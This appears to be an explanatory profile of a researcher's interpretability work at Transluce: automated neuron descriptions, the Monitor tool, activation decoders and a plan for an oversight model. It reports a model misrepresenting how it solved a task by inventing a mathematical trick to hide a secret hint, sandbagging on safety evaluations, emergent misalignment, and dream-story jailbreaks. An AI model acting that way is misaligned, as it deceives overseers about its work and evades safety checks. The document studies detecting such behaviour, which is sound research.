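Other work has extended the idea from facts to behaviour. Jan Betley, who built the coin experiments, led a follow-up, "Tell Me About Yourself", which found that models trained to make risky choices or write insecure code could describe these habits, even though the training data contained no descriptions of them. Evans, who conceived and managed *Connecting the Dots*, also lists two related papers from 2025. "Subliminal Learning" reports that models can pass on traits through hidden signals in data,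 and "Emergent Misalignment" reports that training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave more broadly. These effects make filtering even harder, because developers can't remove signals that nobody has noticed.

### Why did Choi change direction?

Choi does not seem to have explained the move publicly, so one can only infer motives from the papers and the people involved. Earlier in 2023, Yonadav Shavit had published a broader plan for checking whether developers follow rules on large training runs, and his paper with Choi addressed one part of it. Both held Open Phil AI Fellowships and may have met that way, since Open Philanthropy planned to bring its fellows together once or twice a year. Choi's experience with training suited the problem.

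*Connecting the Dots* came out of the Astra Fellowship, which Choi, Treutlein and Betley did with Evans. Choi and Treutlein were joint first authors, and Choi built the city and parity experiments and made the figures. Treutlein and colleagues posted a summary on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, on 21 June 2024, and released their code through Choi's GitHub account. They presented the paper at NeurIPS that December. In both projects, a collaborator had already set out the central problem, so Choi may have turned to AI safety as much because of the people she worked with as because of a plan.

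Choi's other paper from those months, *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024), was about numerical prediction, not safety. Language models were given some data points and a written description of a problem, and predicted further values with a measure of uncertainty. On purely numerical tests, the Mixtral-8×7B model, without extra training, gave better probability estimates than a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, on 10 of 12 functions.

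## What has Choi built at Transluce, and how well does it work?

At Transluce, Choi began studying what happens inside models, after earlier work on what goes into them. Choi is the first author of the lab's work on neuron descriptions and of a study of what a model assumes about its users, and the second author of work on a system that answers questions about a model's activations.

### Describing every neuron in a model

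A person can often work out what a neuron responds to by reading text that activates it strongly, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged that people still wrote better descriptions. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi and colleagues adapted the method to make the descriptions better and cheaper.

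They first collected exemplars, the excerpts on which each neuron is most active, from a large set of chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. Neurons in this model can output negative or positive numbers, so each neuron got two sets. One neuron's most negative exemplars are about the US Pacific Northwest, and its most positive include mentions of the east coast.

An explainer, GPT-4o-mini, then read 10 to 20 exemplars with the most active tokens marked, and wrote a description. Single attempts were often poor, so the researchers took many and kept the best. Neuron 8883 in layer 31 shows how much attempts can differ. Its exemplars include a shareholder notice in capitals, a Russian chatbot answer and an Italian sentence about black holes, and the explainer offered five descriptions of them:

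| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Certain marked terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The "stability" candidate probably mistook spelling for meaning, since "stable" contains "ab".

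The scores come from a simulator, a second language model that sees only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations:

score = covariance(predicted, real) / (standard deviation of predicted × standard deviation of real)

Suppose the text is "He left the lab" and the real activations on its four words are 0, 0, 2 and 8. A simulator given the "ab" description might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, which scores 0.97, while one given a vague description might predict 6, 4, 5 and 5, which scores 0. In practice, the researchers pooled the tokens from 25 held-out excerpts, 20 that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. The random excerpts lower the scores of descriptions so broad that they would fit almost anything.

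Prompting a large model to do the scoring would have been too slow, so they finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the simulator. They also had the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, write 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, then finetuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The original explainer needed about 150 attempts to match the finetuned one's results with 50.

The finetuned explainer then made 25 attempts to explain each set of exemplars in the whole model. The total cost was about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. A small Llama explainer, trained on these results, scored slightly higher still.

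### Are they better than a person's descriptions?

Four people first tried describing neurons. The one who scored consistently higher than the others, a member of the research team, then described 100 random neurons. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the human ones, and scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

But the explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the person wrote about three descriptions. Unlike the explainer, the person could see each score and revise, but more attempts reliably raise the best score, so the comparison doesn't show that the explainer is better per attempt. For someone who just wants descriptions, the extra attempts hardly matter because they cost a few cents. The person took 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that speed describing every neuron in the model would take about 27,500 hours.

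The simulator's scores may also have been biased towards the machine's descriptions, since it was trained on machine-written ones. When the researchers used a larger Llama without that training, the gap narrowed to 0.38 against 0.34. An explainer trained on the descriptions a simulator scores highest can pick up phrasing that helps the simulator more than it helps people. Asked about this in the comments on his essay *Oversight Assistants*, Steinhardt (2026) said it was "probably happening", but that the higher-scoring descriptions had seemed better when the team checked some by hand. Those checks are weaker evidence than a blind test with outside readers. The safest reading is that the descriptions are roughly as good as an expert's, which is already impressive at that price.

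The scores also provide little information about moderate activations, because most of the test text activates the neuron strongly. Choi and colleagues acknowledged this, and had noticed neurons that contributed to an answer at activation levels their exemplars didn't cover.

### What a neuron does to the output

A description based on exemplars covers what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the model's answer, and the two can differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on text about bidding and competition and makes the word "war" more likely, as in "bidding war".

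Researchers tested Transluce's descriptions on 2,560 neurons, using data that Choi had shared with them. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the neuron according to its description, and others that shouldn't. The descriptions passed 89.8% of the time, more often than those from any other method. In the output test, the researchers forced the neuron to extreme values while Llama continued phrases such as "I think that", and did the same with two random neurons. A judge model then picked the set of texts that it thought matched the description. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

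This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by switching neurons on or off. But the best alternative, which looks at the words a neuron directly promotes, reached only 45.8% and did much worse on the input side. Single neurons may have too small an effect on the text for any short description to predict it well.

### Why describe neurons at all?

By 2024 many researchers had stopped trying to interpret single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, and were using sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

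Choi and colleagues gave two reasons for staying with neurons. Good neuron descriptions were already useful, and they didn't require the computation needed to train an autoencoder. A neuron with mixed meanings might also cause errors, which researchers could miss if they looked only at an autoencoder's cleaned-up features. The team had seen neurons for the Bible activate on unrelated text.

Later work supports this choice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations involve as few neurons as autoencoder features. Choi is not a co-author, but Steinhardt and Schwettmann are, so the finding isn't independent of the lab.

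*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, provides better support. It studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. These descriptions could be used to distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

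Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is among its highest or lowest 3%. This makes it more reasonable to describe neurons by their strongest activations, although Choi's exemplars come from far less than 3% of the text. The Goodfire results support the choice of neurons, but they don't test Transluce's descriptions.

### Monitor

Choi also worked on Monitor, the viewing tool behind the rupee example in the opening section, with Meng, Huang, Neil Chowdhury, Steinhardt and Schwettmann. A user chats with Llama, sees descriptions of the neurons involved in an answer, and can strengthen or suppress groups of them. The team used it to study why Llama often says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Neurons related to dates were active, and suppressing them corrected the error. That evidence doesn't depend on the descriptions being exactly right.

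Monitor groups neurons by the similarity of their descriptions, and a language model gives each group a title. Choi and colleagues found that the groups were sometimes uninformative. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody scores the titles against real activations.

In one paper, researchers outside Transluce gave Llama 54 moral prompts and counted the neurons with ethics-related descriptions, which made up about 5% of those listed. The highest-ranked of these neurons was typically third by activation on versions of the trolley problem, where one chooses whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and ninth on other dilemmas and role-playing prompts. The researchers didn't suppress any neurons, so these rankings can't show whether the neurons influenced Llama's verdicts.

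### What a model assumes about its user

The next step was to train a model to answer questions about activations directly. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt introduced a method for this, LatentQA, in 2024. It feeds one model's activations into a second model, the decoder, as if they were words, followed by a question in plain English.

In November 2025, Choi, Huang, Schwettmann and Steinhardt applied this to users in "Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users". Correct answers to train on are hard to find, because nobody can look up a model's assumptions about a user. So they asked the subject model several questions after each conversation, and kept the conversation only if the answers all implied the same thing about the user, such as being married or unemployed. The resulting dataset, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes. Its labels are noisy and can capture only assumptions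 that show in the model's behaviour. Letting the decoder use activations from every layer made it much better at steering the subject model.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

A decoder's answer is hard to check if it depends on thousands of numbers. In December 2025, Huang and colleagues introduced the Predictive Concept Decoder, which has two parts: an encoder that reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder that answers questions from that list.

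The encoder takes the 4,096 numbers for each token at one layer of Llama and scores them against 32,768 learned concepts, each a direction in the space of activations. It keeps the 16 highest scores:

output = *W*₂ × Top16(*W*₁ × activations + *b*)

*W*₁ and *b* produce the scores, Top16 sets all but the 16 largest to zero, and *W*₂ turns the result back into numbers that a language model can take as input. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition, receives only this output and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to keep information useful for many different questions.

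Training has two stages. In pretraining, the researchers cut web passages into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama read the first two, the encoder compressed its activations on the second, and the decoder learned to predict the third. This needs no labels, so any web text will do. In one long run, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use, until the researchers added a term to the loss that nudges unused concepts towards the current activations. In finetuning, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder on SynthSys questions about 78 attributes, holding back age and gender for testing. With enough pretraining, the system did about as well on these two as LatentQA, which reads the full activations.

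They then tried it on behaviour that Llama tends not to report:

- **Jailbreaks**, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. One trick hides the request in a story about a dream. When asked what Llama was thinking about, the decoder recognised the harmful request in 50% of these cases, while LatentQA and asking Llama itself stayed below 30%.
- **Secret hints.** Llama received the answer to a question about a large prime number as a "top-secret shortcut". Asked later whether it had used any shortcuts, it tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder often revealed the hint, though it did best when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit.
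- **Injected concepts.** The researchers added a concept such as "oceans" to Llama's activations while it read the message "Hi." The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama did.

The limit is supposed to make answers easier to check, but it can also discard information the decoder needs. On another jailbreak, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

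The checking works unevenly. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues found a supporting concept among the most active ones in 48 of 50 cases. But its description covers full stops and references to future events as well as legal contexts, so it could be active for many other reasons. The case of 9.11 and 9.9 is more convincing because concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90% of the time, and the Monitor experiments had already shown that date neurons contribute to the error.

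More training data made the concepts easier to interpret up to about 100 million tokens. Beyond that they improved little, and a standard sparse autoencoder that was allowed 50 active features overtook them. The autoencoder was also better at finding features directly related to the injected concepts. All of these tests used one fairly small model.

### Reading thoughts or reading the prompt?

These decoders may share the problems of activation oracles, which are closely related. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers are often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently make things up when pressed for detail. Many apparent successes come from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that, without extracting anything about the model's reasoning.

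Pretraining on web text teaches a Predictive Concept Decoder a similar skill. In the secret-hint test, the prompt contained the words "top-secret shortcut", and the jailbreak prompts contained the harmful requests. A decoder could do well on both tests just by recovering that text. It would still be useful, since Llama had the same text and often gave a worse account of it, but it wouldn't be reading hidden thoughts. The injected concepts are a better test because the message "Hi." contains no clue to them.

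*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) places both the user study and Predictive Concept Decoders in the same research direction as its own work. Better training data and activations from more layers made its oracles less vague, but they still often made things up. On a secret-word guessing task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers that at least eight out of ten attempts agreed on raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions answered.

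### The plan for an oversight model

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) describes how Transluce plans to train an oversight model. Steinhardt is the sole author, so the claims are his and not Choi's.

He proposes writing each question as a Python program that runs an experiment. To look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, a program would generate tasks of a given kind and run the subject model on each with and without a "safety eval" label. It would then print whether quality dropped, followed by the kind of task. To predict this text, a model must learn to infer from "quality dropped" which tasks are likely to cause the drop. *Foundation Models for Oversight* targets about 100,000 programs, drawn from experiments in published papers, with 10,000 inputs each, for roughly a trillion tokens of training data.

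Such data records what the programs actually printed, so Steinhardt argues that it can never be "wrong". But many of the programs use another language model to judge quality or intent, and if that model is mistaken, the oversight model will learn to predict its mistakes.

Steinhardt also cites the neuron descriptions as evidence that small specialised models can beat large general ones. His January essay says the 8-billion-parameter explainer outperformed GPT-4, but the 2024 results compare it with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, so they support a more modest claim. For the plan itself, he suggests reusing a technique from Choi's later user study that packs activations from every layer into the space of a single token.
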